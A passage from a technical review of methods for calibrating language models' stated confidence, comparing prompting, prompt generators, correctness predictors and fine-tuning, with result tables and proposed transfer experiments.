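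The program then writes out the record, round by round, and places it before every test question. For each round, the record lists the chosen option, the stated confidence, the correct option and the score, followed by running averages and a verdict. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong option with 80% confidence in the first round and lost 57 points, and the record includes the line "You are currently overconfident." The whole prefix takes up 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. A request to adjust the confidence if it was too high or too low comes next, followed by the test question and the words "Let's think step by step."

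Fang and colleagues say the method needs no labelled calibration set. The game does need the correct answers to its 50 questions, but these come from a public dataset, so developers need no labels for their own task. Reflective Prompt Tuning and *Prompt4Trust* both require such labels.

### What "Let's think step by step" contributes

Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, o3-mini, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20B on three datasets: MMLU-Pro (academic questions with up to ten options), TriviaQA and GSM8K (school mathematics). They ran each combination of model and dataset five times with 500 questions. They also tested the prefix and the step-by-step request separately. The table averages results over the twelve combinations. An added column shows the Brier score of a constant forecast at each combination's accuracy.

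| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, constant forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.641 |
| Prefix only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.163 | 0.658 |
| "Let's think step by step" only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.153 | 0.677 |

A familiar five-word sentence, which requires no labels and no search, accounts for 80% of the reduction in ECE. It also gives higher average accuracy and AUROC than the full method. Someone who saw only the first and last rows could easily attribute most of the improvement to the game instead.

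This sentence helped mainly because the plain request was poorly suited to mathematics questions. It asked for an answer and a confidence in a fixed format, without asking for any reasoning. On GSM8K, the step-by-step request raised Llama's accuracy from 12.8% to 85.1% and Gemma's from 29.8% to 95.4%. Both models had already been stating high confidence, so the higher accuracy lowered their ECEs, by 0.70 and 0.65 respectively. These two combinations of model and dataset account for 78% of the total ECE reduction from step-by-step reasoning.

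Without those two combinations, the average ECE is 0.222 for the plain request, 0.192 with the prefix, 0.183 with the step-by-step request and 0.144 with both, so the prefix and the step-by-step request help about equally. The prefix has the steadier effect, lowering average ECE by 0.03 to 0.04 with or without step-by-step reasoning, whether or not the two extreme combinations are included.

o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B already reason before they answer, and asking them to do so raised their average ECE slightly, from 0.101 to 0.105 and from 0.159 to 0.179. Kriz and colleagues' fixed instruction, which included "think step-by-step", had also done little for calibration. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which tested language models on questions about cause and effect, found that step-by-step prompts lowered the ECE of a Gemma 4 model on three datasets without consistently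 improving AUROC. No style of prompt was best across its models and datasets.

A study of trained or searched prompts should therefore include at least two hand-written baselines, one that lets the model reason before it answers and one that also tells it how often it is right. The model should state its confidence after its reasoning, as Fang and colleagues ask it to, rather than before, as it does in the replies that Kriz and colleagues print.

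### Whether the record needs to be a record

The prefix had mixed effects on discrimination. Without step-by-step reasoning, it raised average AUROC from 0.565 to 0.606 for Llama and from 0.558 to 0.651 for Gemma, but lowered it from 0.720 to 0.684 for o3-mini and from 0.721 to 0.692 for gpt-oss-20B. On the two reasoning models, it lowered ECE but worsened discrimination, as one might expect from a general reminder to be less confident.

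The length of the game mattered little. On three of the four combinations that Fang and colleagues tested, a 10-round record gave a slightly lower ECE than a 50-round one, such as 0.077 against 0.106 for Llama on GSM8K. With 100 rounds, Llama's ECE on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.329 to 0.382. Ten questions are too few to measure a model's accuracy at different confidence levels, so the record may help mainly by showing the model that it is overconfident.

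The scoring rule made little difference either. For comparison, Fang and colleagues used a version that adds c − ¼ for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. They call this a proper rule too, but it isn't. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score is:

q(c − ¼) − (1 − q)(c − ¼) = (2q − 1)(c − ¼)

When q is above one half, this rises with c up to the maximum, so a player who is right 60% of the time should state 99%. Yet average ECE was only 0.011 worse with this rule. If the models had worked out the best strategy from the scores, the rule should have made them more overconfident. They seem to have responded to the verdicts and the visible errors instead.

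A short sentence with the figures from the Llama example, such as "On 50 earlier questions you averaged 83% confidence and were right on 65%", would test this. It would also remove most of the prefix's tokens. A record from a different model would be another useful control. If it worked as well, the benefit would not depend mainly on the model's own experience. The instructions around the record also need a control, because the full method includes an instruction to give honest confidence and a maximum of 99%, while the plain request allows 100%.

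### Calibration as part of the search score

An earlier paper, *Transfer-Prompting* (Chang, Chang and Wu, 2025), used a selection rule similar to the one in Reflective Prompt Tuning. Its score for each prompt gave equal weight to accuracy, ECE, AUROC and two measures of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. At each step, one language model read earlier prompts and their scores and proposed eight new prompts, which a second model tested. The search ran first on several related tasks and then on the target task.

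For GPT-4, the reported results are good on all three datasets of common-sense and logical reasoning.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.28 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| CosmosQA | 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.22 → 0.14 | 0.64 → 0.74 |

In an overconfident model, each percentage point of accuracy gained lowers ECE by about 0.01 if the average confidence stays the same. Accuracy gains would then explain half of the ECE reduction on LogiQA, five eighths on CosmosQA and all of it on OpenBookQA. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence itself improved, though some of the rise may come from changes in which questions GPT-4 answered correctly.

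Smaller models did less well. On LogiQA, the ECE of Llama 2 7B fell from 0.54 to 0.45, but its accuracy also fell from 32% to 29% and its AUROC from 0.38 to 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The new prompt lowered the model's overall confidence by roughly 12 points. Vicuna 7B showed the same pattern, with ECE falling from 0.64 to 0.44.

It is hard to attribute any of this to the calibration terms in the score, because Chang and colleagues computed those terms from token probabilities, whereas the results in the table are for stated confidence. They also did not run the search with accuracy alone. Although the score rewards calibration, the winning prompts for medical questions never mention confidence, and neither does the guidance prompt that Kriz and colleagues print. One winning prompt begins "As a medical expert" and asks for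 answers based on medical knowledge and clinical evidence.

### Forecasts without an answer to correct

Questions about future events avoid this mixture of effects. The model's whole answer is the probability that an event will happen, so a prompt can't improve the Brier score by fixing the answer's format or correcting a sum. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request on 100 such questions, using four models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

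None of the prompts significantly improved the Brier score after correction for multiple comparisons. The best, which asked the model to reason in terms of frequencies, lowered it by 0.014. A warning about overconfidence had an estimated effect of 0.000. Two prompts, including one that asked for Bayesian reasoning, made the forecasts significantly worse, by about 0.03 each. A second study added combined prompts and automatically generated ones, but none gave a robust improvement.

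Part of the explanation may be that these models had less overconfidence to correct. With the plain request, their forecasts were on average 13 points away from 50%, whereas GPT-4.1 began near 99% on HotPotQA. Schoenegger and colleagues did not optimise their prompts against the Brier score round by round, as Reflective Prompt Tuning does, so such a search on forecasting questions might still find a better prompt.

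## Transfer tests: whether the gains belong to one model

Developers replace their models often, and a generator that works with only one downstream model would need retraining each time. Kriz and colleagues hoped to avoid this by training their generator with a small, cheap model and then using it with larger ones. Calibration improved on both of the larger models they tried, but by much less than on the small one, and both gave fewer correct answers.

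### The generator on two larger models

The two models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B. They answered the same PMC-VQA test questions as before, and the generator had no further training. This appears to be the only direct test so far of whether a calibration generator transfers.

| Downstream model | Method | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy | Accuracy at 85% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
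| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Plain request | 0.387 | 0.396 | 52.15% | 53.05% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fixed instruction | 0.341 | 0.356 | 52.75% | 55.78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Trained generator | 0.289 | 0.317 | 48.65% | 74.65% |
| InternVL3-14B | Plain request | 0.371 | 0.377 | 54.35% | 54.55% |
| InternVL3-14B | Fixed instruction | 0.354 | 0.367 | 54.35% | 55.17% |
| InternVL3-14B | Trained generator | 0.302 | 0.327 | 51.17% | 63.97% |

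The generator had the lowest ECE on both models, but its advantage shrank considerably compared with the model used in training.

| Downstream model | ECE reduction from the plain request | ECE reduction from the fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B (used in training) | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25% | 15% |
| InternVL3-14B | 19% | 15% |

The fixed instruction, which needs no training, achieved almost half of the generator's improvement over the plain request on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a quarter of it on InternVL3-14B.

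If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, which is likely here, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the generator lowered average stated confidence from about 91% to 78% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by about 10 points on InternVL3-14B, compared with roughly 35 points on the training model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence fell by 13 points, but its ECE fell by only 10 because its accuracy also fell.

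A constant forecast would again have done better on these measures. If a developer had kept the plain request and replaced every stated confidence with 50%, the Brier score would have been 0.25 on both models, the ECEs would have been about 0.02 and 0.04, and accuracy would have stayed at the plain request's higher level.

The high-confidence answers are better evidence for the generator. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their accuracy was 26 percentage points above the model's overall accuracy, close to the 30-point difference on the training model. On InternVL3-14B, the difference was 13 points. Kriz and colleagues do not report how many answers were in each group, but the published percentages require at least 71 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 136 for InternVL3-14B. Even at those minimum sizes, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 64% to 85% and 56% to 72%, both above the models' overall accuracy. Still,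 more than a third of InternVL3-14B's high-confidence answers were wrong.

This pattern may arise because the generator learned two things: which types of question are hard and how strongly to discourage confidence. The first could help with any downstream model, but the second may help only with a model that resembles the one used in training.

The smaller ECE reductions don't prove this, because Kriz and colleagues did not train a generator on either of the larger models for comparison. Perhaps no guidance prompt can lower ECE as much on those models. Wording does affect Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since the fixed instruction lowered its ECE by 0.046, nearly twice the reduction on the training model. The same instruction lowered InternVL3-14B's ECE by 0.017.

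The test also covered a narrow range of models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a successor to the training model. InternVL3-14B has a different design, but its language component also comes from the Qwen2.5 family.

### Whether the accuracy is comparable

Accuracy on the larger models, which Kriz and colleagues describe as "comparable", was 3.5 points lower than with the plain request on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3.2 points lower on InternVL3-14B. That is about 70 and 64 fewer right answers out of 2,000.

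If the two methods had answered separate sets of 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2000) = 0.016

Each loss is about two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both methods answered the same questions, which usually makes the standard error smaller. If the generator switched a fifth of the answers between right and wrong, the standard error would be 1.0 point, and both losses would exceed three standard errors.

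"Comparable" is therefore too generous. On the training model, Kriz and colleagues presented a lead of 3.65 points over the previous best system as a new state of the art, so a loss of about the same size deserves similar weight. A clinic might accept that loss in return for a reliable group of high-confidence answers, but it should know about the loss first.

Differences in formatting can't explain the losses, because nearly all replies were readable with either method. The larger models therefore had little to gain from better formatting, which had produced most of the accuracy improvement on the training model. Hints in the guidance prompts could explain the losses, since Batorski and Swoboda found that hints did more harm to larger frozen models. The blank-image test proposed earlier would help check this.

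### Why a generator may fit only one model

A generator trained with one downstream model can adapt to how overconfident that model is and to which wording changes its stated confidence. Another model may differ in both respects.

A generator trained on one model can make another model's confidence less accurate if the two differ in overconfidence, even if both react to wording in the same way. Suppose a weak model is right on 50% of questions and always states 90% confidence. A generator learns to add text that lowers the model's stated confidence by 35 points. A developer then uses the generator with a strong model that also always states 90% but is right on 90% of questions. The added text lowers the strong model's stated confidence to 55%, which is 35 points below its accuracy.

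| Model | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, overconfident | 50% | 90% | 55% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Strong, calibrated | 90% | 90% | 55% | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The same text removes most of the weak model's error but makes the strong model underconfident by 35 points. People would spend time checking answers they could have accepted. If a strong model used several confidence levels and the text lowered them all equally, recalibrating on labelled answers from that model could correct the underconfidence.

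Kriz and colleagues did not test this case. Both larger models were overconfident by almost 40 points, so lowering their confidence was the right correction. The danger is greater with stronger models that have less overconfidence to remove.

Numerical corrections are simpler than generators but depend on the model in a similar way. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections on Llama and Qwen models, then applied each model's correction to the other. On GSMHard, a difficult set of mathematics questions, both swapped corrections lowered ECE. On the easier GSM8K, Llama's correction made little difference to Qwen's calibration, while Qwen's correction made Llama's substantially worse. A developer can refit such a correction on a few hundred labelled answers, but retraining a generator takes tens of thousands of calls to the downstream model.

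Models also react differently to the same wording. In the benchmark by Byun and colleagues, asking for three guesses more than halved InternVL3-8B's ECE on open questions but raised Qwen3-VL-8B's. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences across eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models read two texts and judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each question, Chlenski and colleagues used the token probabilities to calculate log-odds, which measure how strongly the model favoured one label over another. They then replaced the system prompt, the general instruction that precedes each question, and calculated the log-odds again.

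With the new prompts, one model's log-odds explained 48% of the variation in another's on average. But the change in one model's log-odds explained only 9% of the variation in the other's change. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the figures were 84% and 10%. Two models can therefore favour similar answers but respond differently to new wording. This evidence is indirect because it uses token probabilities rather than stated confidence, though token probabilities are closer to confidence than accuracy is.

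Some wording may not affect stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models did not lower their stated confidence as the penalty for wrong answers rose. This is reasonable, since the chance of being right doesn't depend on the penalty. But if a generator learned to lower one model's confidence by stressing the danger of mistakes, its text might have no effect on a model whose stated confidence doesn't change with such warnings.

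Model families can also state different confidence values after the same training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes using the same objective to train a Qwen model and a Llama model to state their confidence. Afterward, Qwen used a few values, most of them low, while Llama used a broader range. Prompt text suited to one of these models could easily be wrong for the other.

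### Moving searched prompts between models

Most research on prompt transfer concerns accuracy, and most of it uses one searched prompt for all questions. Such a prompt normally loses some of its gain on new questions, even with the same model, because the search partly fits it to the examples used. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used to tune them, but by only 5.2 points on new questions. This overfitting can't explain why the *Prompt4Trust* generator helped other models less, because all three downstream models answered the same test questions.

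Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger transfer experiments in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They used six search methods to improve the prompts of eight models on chess puzzles, starting from one sentence that asked for the best move. They then tested the best prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, on the other seven of the eight models, using 559 test puzzles.

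Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a system that chooses from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy on all seven others by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any prompt tuned for DeepSeek itself achieved on average.

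A large gain on the training model therefore poorly predicts how well a prompt will transfer. But Lesort and colleagues chose each source prompt by its best single run on the test puzzles, which inflates its result on the training model and makes the loss on moving to another model look larger than it is.

Chlenski and colleagues found less transfer. They used GEPA to optimise a prompt for each of their eleven models, then tested every prompt on every model with 400 questions from the same task as before. When a prompt came from a different model, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points. Moving a prompt from one model to another could help even when moving one in the opposite direction did not. On average, models gave the same answer as with their original prompt on 90% of questions.

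The starting prompts may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The chess prompt gave no advice on how to find a move, so many kinds of advice could improve it. Chlenski and colleagues started from an instruction that already explained the task and the permitted labels, which left less for a new prompt to add.

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from image questions. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) describes prompts tuned with a new method on three vision-language models and then tested on a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. They averaged 71.5% to 73.1% across eight sets of questions, five of them medical. A prompt tuned directly on Qwen3.5-4B reached 70.3% with an older method, TextGrad, and 75.0% with the new one. A prompt tuned on another model can therefore beat one tuned on the target model with a weaker method, but tuning on the target model is still best when the method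 is the same.

A prompt tuned for one model can also sharply lower another model's score. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tests prompts on grammar correction using F0.5, a score that gives more weight to avoiding false corrections than to finding every error. A prompt tuned for Qwen3-8B raised that model's score from 50.7 to 52.3. A prompt tuned for a Gemini model lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 23.6 because it missed many errors. The same Gemini prompt slightly raised a Claude model's score, from 57.6 to 58.4.

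The method that produces a prompt may affect how well the prompt transfers. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Loss, No Gain* that repeated revision fills prompts with details about particular mistakes. When their method, GRACE, stops making progress, it rewrites the prompt to be shorter and more general. They report that prompts tuned this way on DeepSeek-V3 transferred better to other models than prompts from rival methods. But prompts that transfer better than others can still lose much of their gain on a new model.

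Transfer also depends on the receiving model. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) removed parts of example prompts until any further cut would have changed the output. The short versions produced with some models also worked on other models, and some models could use short versions from most of the others. Developers should therefore test the exact pair of models rather than assume that a prompt will transfer.

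### Generators that give advice

*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) uses a setup similar to that of *Prompt4Trust*. A small model, the advisor, learns through reinforcement learning to write advice for each input to a frozen model, the student. The paper reports that a developer can train an advisor with a small, cheap student and then use that advisor with frontier models without further tuning.

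This supports the training plan that Kriz and colleagues proposed, but successful transfer of task advice is only weak evidence that calibration advice will transfer. The advisor's reward depends on how well the student does its task, and advice about a task can remain useful to a new student because the task hasn't changed. Advice that corrects overconfidence, however, has to match the student.

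### New questions and new versions

A transfer test can also keep the downstream model the same and change the questions. Kriz and colleagues did not test this kind of transfer, because they used PMC-VQA for both training and testing. *APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an encouraging result for accuracy. A prompt tuned to separate overlapping conversations in an online chat about Ubuntu software also beat hand-written prompts, with the same model, on chats about other topics and from another platform.

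Calibration may be harder to carry over to new questions because accuracy can change sharply between datasets. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports results for a separate predictor of GPT-4.1's correctness, trained on one dataset and tested on another. ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.61 across the 56 pairs of datasets, and was above 0.20 for every pair that included HLE, an exceptionally hard exam. A predictor trained on easy questions can be far too optimistic on hard ones, and training on hard questions can cause the opposite error.

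In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, the direction of transfer also mattered. Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, but corrections fitted on GSMHard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K.

A third kind of transfer is from one version of a model to the next. This matters to API users because the provider may replace the model. Kriz and colleagues did not isolate the effect of a version change, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B is both newer and much larger than the training model. Chlenski and colleagues have indirect evidence from Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters. When they removed single sentences from the input, the change in one version's log-odds explained 83% of the variation in the other's, the highest figure for any pair. But a new system prompt affected GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 very differently, even though the two models gave similar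 answers. A developer should therefore retest a generator after an update, even if accuracy has hardly changed.

### A test that would settle the matter

A better experiment would train one generator with several downstream models and test it on models from families not used in training. With four training models, each batch could use one of them, so the total number of calls would not have to rise. The generator could also receive the downstream model's average confidence and its accuracy on about 50 labelled questions. It could then learn to lower an overconfident model's confidence and leave a calibrated model's confidence unchanged. Fang and colleagues adapt to each model more simply, by building a new record of its mistakes.

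The held-out models should include a newer version of a training model and several strong recent models, at least one of them already well calibrated. For each held-out model, the researchers should also train a separate generator on that model. This would show how much improvement was possible and allow them to calculate the share that transfer retained:

retained share = (ECE with plain request − ECE with transferred generator) / (ECE with plain request − ECE with the model's own generator)

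For example, suppose ECE is 0.40 with the plain request, 0.30 with the transferred generator and 0.15 with the model's own generator. The transferred generator reduces ECE by 0.10 and the model's own generator reduces it by 0.25, so transfer retains 40% of the gain. The same calculation works for gains in AUROC.

The comparison also needs a searched prompt and a numerical correction. The correction should use the same 50 labelled answers from the new model, because a developer with those answers could choose the correction instead. All methods should follow the same rule for unreadable replies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each one as a random answer with 25% confidence on four-option questions, since leaving them out makes models that often refuse hard questions look better than they are.

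ECE, AUROC and accuracy would together distinguish the main possibilities. If ECE falls but AUROC doesn't rise, the generator has probably learned little more than to lower confidence. If AUROC rises on model families it wasn't trained on and accuracy holds steady, it has learned something general about which answers are likely to be correct. If its prompts make a calibrated model underconfident, the correction is specific to the models used in training.

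The test set should be larger than the 2,000 questions Kriz and colleagues used. If the generator switches a fifth of the answers between right and wrong, about 4,000 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point loss in accuracy. Several training runs with different random starts would show how much the results depend on luck.

Researchers have tried only some parts of this design.

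| Part of the test | Calibration generators | Prompts or advisors tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Test on models not used in training | Yes, two models | Yes, up to eleven models |
| Train one generator with several downstream models | No | No, in the studies above |
| Compare with a prompt or generator tuned for the new model | No | Yes, for searched prompts |
| Include strong recent models | No | Yes, for advisors |
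| Report ECE | Yes | No |
| Report AUROC | No | No |
| Report accuracy | Yes | Yes, for searched prompts |

Calculating AUROC from Kriz and colleagues' existing outputs for the two larger models would be a useful first step. It would require no new training and would show whether the generator improved the ranking of all answers or only identified a small group of more reliable ones.

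## Alternatives: training a confidence predictor or the model itself

Instead of training a prompt generator, a developer with a few thousand labelled questions can use them to train a small model to predict whether each answer is right, or to train the answering model to state its confidence more accurately. If the answering model's weights are open, a program can also check its internal calculations for signs that an answer is likely to be wrong. Several of these methods have separated right answers from wrong ones well, but the published tests use different models and conditions from those of Kriz and colleagues.

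### Predicting correctness directly

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, trained a small text-reading model, DeBERTaV3, to estimate whether a larger model had answered correctly. Their method, APRICOT, uses only the question and the answer as text, so it works with models behind an API. Training has three steps:

1. The larger model answers about 12,000 questions, and a program marks the answers.
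2. A clustering method groups questions with similar meanings, and every question gets its group's accuracy as a target. One group has three questions about fluid ounces in an imperial pint, so if the model got two right, the target for all three is 67%.
3. The small model reads each question and answer and learns to output the target.

The table compares this predictor with the confidence that the larger model stated as a percentage. CoQA consists of questions about a supplied passage.

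| Answering model and questions | Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | Stated | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | Predictor | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Stated | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Predictor | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | Stated | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | Predictor | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

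The predictor had the higher AUROC in all three cases. GPT-3.5's stated confidence had a lower ECE on TriviaQA, but the model was right on 85% of those questions, so high confidence on nearly every question was close to its actual accuracy.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried the same idea on a newer answering model, GPT-4o, with Llama 3.1 8B as the predictor. It trained the predictor on HotpotQA and tested it on that dataset and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence to 0.097, and average AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628. About three quarters of the AUROC gain came from one dataset, StrategyQA, so the predictor mostly corrected the level of confidence and did little to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. ECE also improved on kinds of question the predictor wasn't trained on, falling from 0.313 to 0.156 on TruthfulQA.

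A predictor can read the answer, which gives it a large advantage over a prompt generator, which has to write its text before the answer exists. Ulmer and colleagues measured this advantage by training a version of their predictor on the question alone. For Vicuna, adding the answer raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83 on TriviaQA and from 0.70 to 0.82 on CoQA. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, it made almost no difference (0.71 without the answer and 0.72 with it).

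Training is also cheaper, since a predictor needs one marked answer per question, whereas Kriz and colleagues' generator needed eight.

### What a prompt can do that a predictor cannot

A guidance prompt can change the downstream model's answer, for example by including the required format or a diagnosis the model might overlook, whereas a confidence predictor can only flag the answer as doubtful. The main risk is that the prompt can also make answers worse. Accuracy fell by more than three points on both of the larger models that Kriz and colleagues tried, a loss that a predictor could not have caused because it doesn't change the answers.

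With a guidance prompt, the downstream model also writes the answer, explanation and confidence together, which makes them more likely to agree. The example in *Prompt4Trust* shows that they don't always. With a separate predictor, a program has to add the confidence afterwards, and the number may not match the text. A reader could see "this is clearly multiple sclerosis" next to a confidence of 35%.

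This benefit matters most in conversation. For a system that only decides which answers go to an expert, the reply's wording doesn't matter, so a predictor seems the more natural choice. Kriz and colleagues could have tested one on their own data by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the question and the answer and output a probability.

### Training the answering model

*Rewarding Doubt* trains the answering model with the logarithmic reward alone. Tan and colleagues' models stopped answering correctly under this reward, but *Rewarding Doubt* avoids that by splitting each reply into two steps. The model first writes its answer, which stays fixed while it writes a confidence from 0 to 10. Only the second step earns a reward, so the model gains nothing by deliberately answering badly.

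On TriviaQA, this training lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Agreement among sampled answers, which needs no training, had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821. Four other models also improved, though less evenly. Qwen 2.5 3B still had an ECE of 0.148 after training, despite an AUROC of 0.907.

Holding the answer fixed during training doesn't guarantee that the model will give the same answers later, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence. Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.7 points of accuracy and Gemma 2 9B gained 1.4. These changes are small compared with those Tan and colleagues saw.

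Training Llama 3 on trivia also improved its confidence estimates on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE did not improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after). The training apparently helped the model separate its right answers from its wrong ones on other kinds of questions, but did not always bring its confidence closer to its accuracy.

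ConfTuner, which is mainly a method for fine-tuning the answering model, trained in four minutes on four GPUs with 2,000 questions, whereas *Rewarding Doubt* took seven days on one GPU of the same type. Li and colleagues average the squared error over every confidence from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each, instead of sampling one number and scoring it. Across five datasets, average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B.

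This approach removes the randomness of sampling but only partly solves the exploration problem that Wang and colleagues described, because a confidence value that the model almost never outputs still receives a very weak training signal.

### A fine-tuning test on PMC-VQA

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, fine-tuned two models on medical image questions: MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, and Qwen2-VL-7B, a larger version of the downstream model in *Prompt4Trust*. Their training data includes four versions of each question:

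- the original question and image
- the original question with a black image
- the original image with the options shuffled and the wrong ones replaced
- the changed options with a black image

The model answers each question ten times with the image and ten times without it, and the share of right answers in each case becomes the target for its confidence. If it gets eight of ten right with the image and three of ten without it, training pushes it to state about 80% and 30%. A separate term in the loss rewards a difference close to 50 points, so that confidence depends on what the image contributes. Another term pulls confidence towards 50%, because the models otherwise drifted to extreme values, and a last one penalises changes to the words of the answer.

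With 4,000 training questions, this comes to 160,000 sampled answers, four times as many as one pass of Kriz and colleagues' training uses. The fine-tuned model then needs only one answer per question. The table gives results on 2,000 PMC-VQA test questions.

| Model | Method | Trained on | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Plain request | – | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.517 | 48.8% |
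| Qwen2-VL-7B | SteerConf | – | 0.199 | 0.264 | 0.692 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | ConfTuner | OmniMedVQA | 0.229 | 0.295 | 0.672 | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | New method | OmniMedVQA | 0.058 | 0.216 | 0.703 | 49.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | Plain request | – | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.533 | 45.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | SteerConf | – | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.615 | 46.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | ConfTuner | PMC-VQA | 0.468 | 0.462 | 0.578 | 45.9% |
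| MedGemma-4B | New method | PMC-VQA | 0.070 | 0.233 | 0.660 | 46.5% |

A constant forecast at these accuracies has a Brier score of about 0.25, so the new method beat it on both models, and on Qwen2-VL-7B it did so without any training on PMC-VQA. But SteerConf, which uses five answers per question and no labels, ranked Qwen2-VL-7B's answers almost as well, and the difference in AUROC was not statistically significant. Recalibrating SteerConf's confidence scores on a small labelled sample might have closed much of the remaining gap.

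The ConfTuner baseline may be weaker than it should be. When Senoglu and colleagues used it to train MedGemma on PMC-VQA, the model's ECE on PMC-VQA was 0.468, worse than with no training. Training on OmniMedVQA, a different and easier dataset, gave an ECE of 0.299 on PMC-VQA. Since training on PMC-VQA itself gave the worse result, ConfTuner probably needed different settings.

On OmniMedVQA, choosing by ECE would have meant choosing the wrong method. With MedGemma, SteerConf had the lower ECE (0.050 versus 0.184), but the new method had the much higher AUROC (0.926 versus 0.693). The fine-tuned model separated right answers from wrong ones well, averaging 72% confidence on right answers and 32% on wrong ones. Its ECE was high because it was underconfident by about 16 points overall, which recalibration could fix.

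No method worked on MedXpertQA, a set of very hard questions that the models answered correctly about 20% of the time. AUROC stayed near 0.5 throughout. Senoglu and colleagues report that, if Qwen2-VL-7B gave recommendations only above a confidence threshold, fine-tuning would cut wrong recommendations on this dataset from 80 to 20 per 100 patients. But with an AUROC of 0.487, the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so withholding three quarters of the answers at random would have had about the same effect.

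Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's accuracy. Without the penalty for changing the answer's words, MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA fell by 15 points. With the penalty, accuracy on datasets not used in training stayed within a point of its original level.

The 0.058 in this table and the 0.163 that Kriz and colleagues reached can't be used to rank the two methods, because the experimental setups differed. Qwen2-VL-7B has more than three times as many parameters as Kriz and colleagues' downstream model. Senoglu and colleagues asked for confidence from 1 to 10 after a short rationale, whereas Kriz and colleagues used a scale out of 100. Senoglu and colleagues also selected their own 2,000 questions from the test set. A fair comparison would require training a generator for Qwen2-VL-7B and testing it with the same prompt, questions and treatment of unreadable replies.

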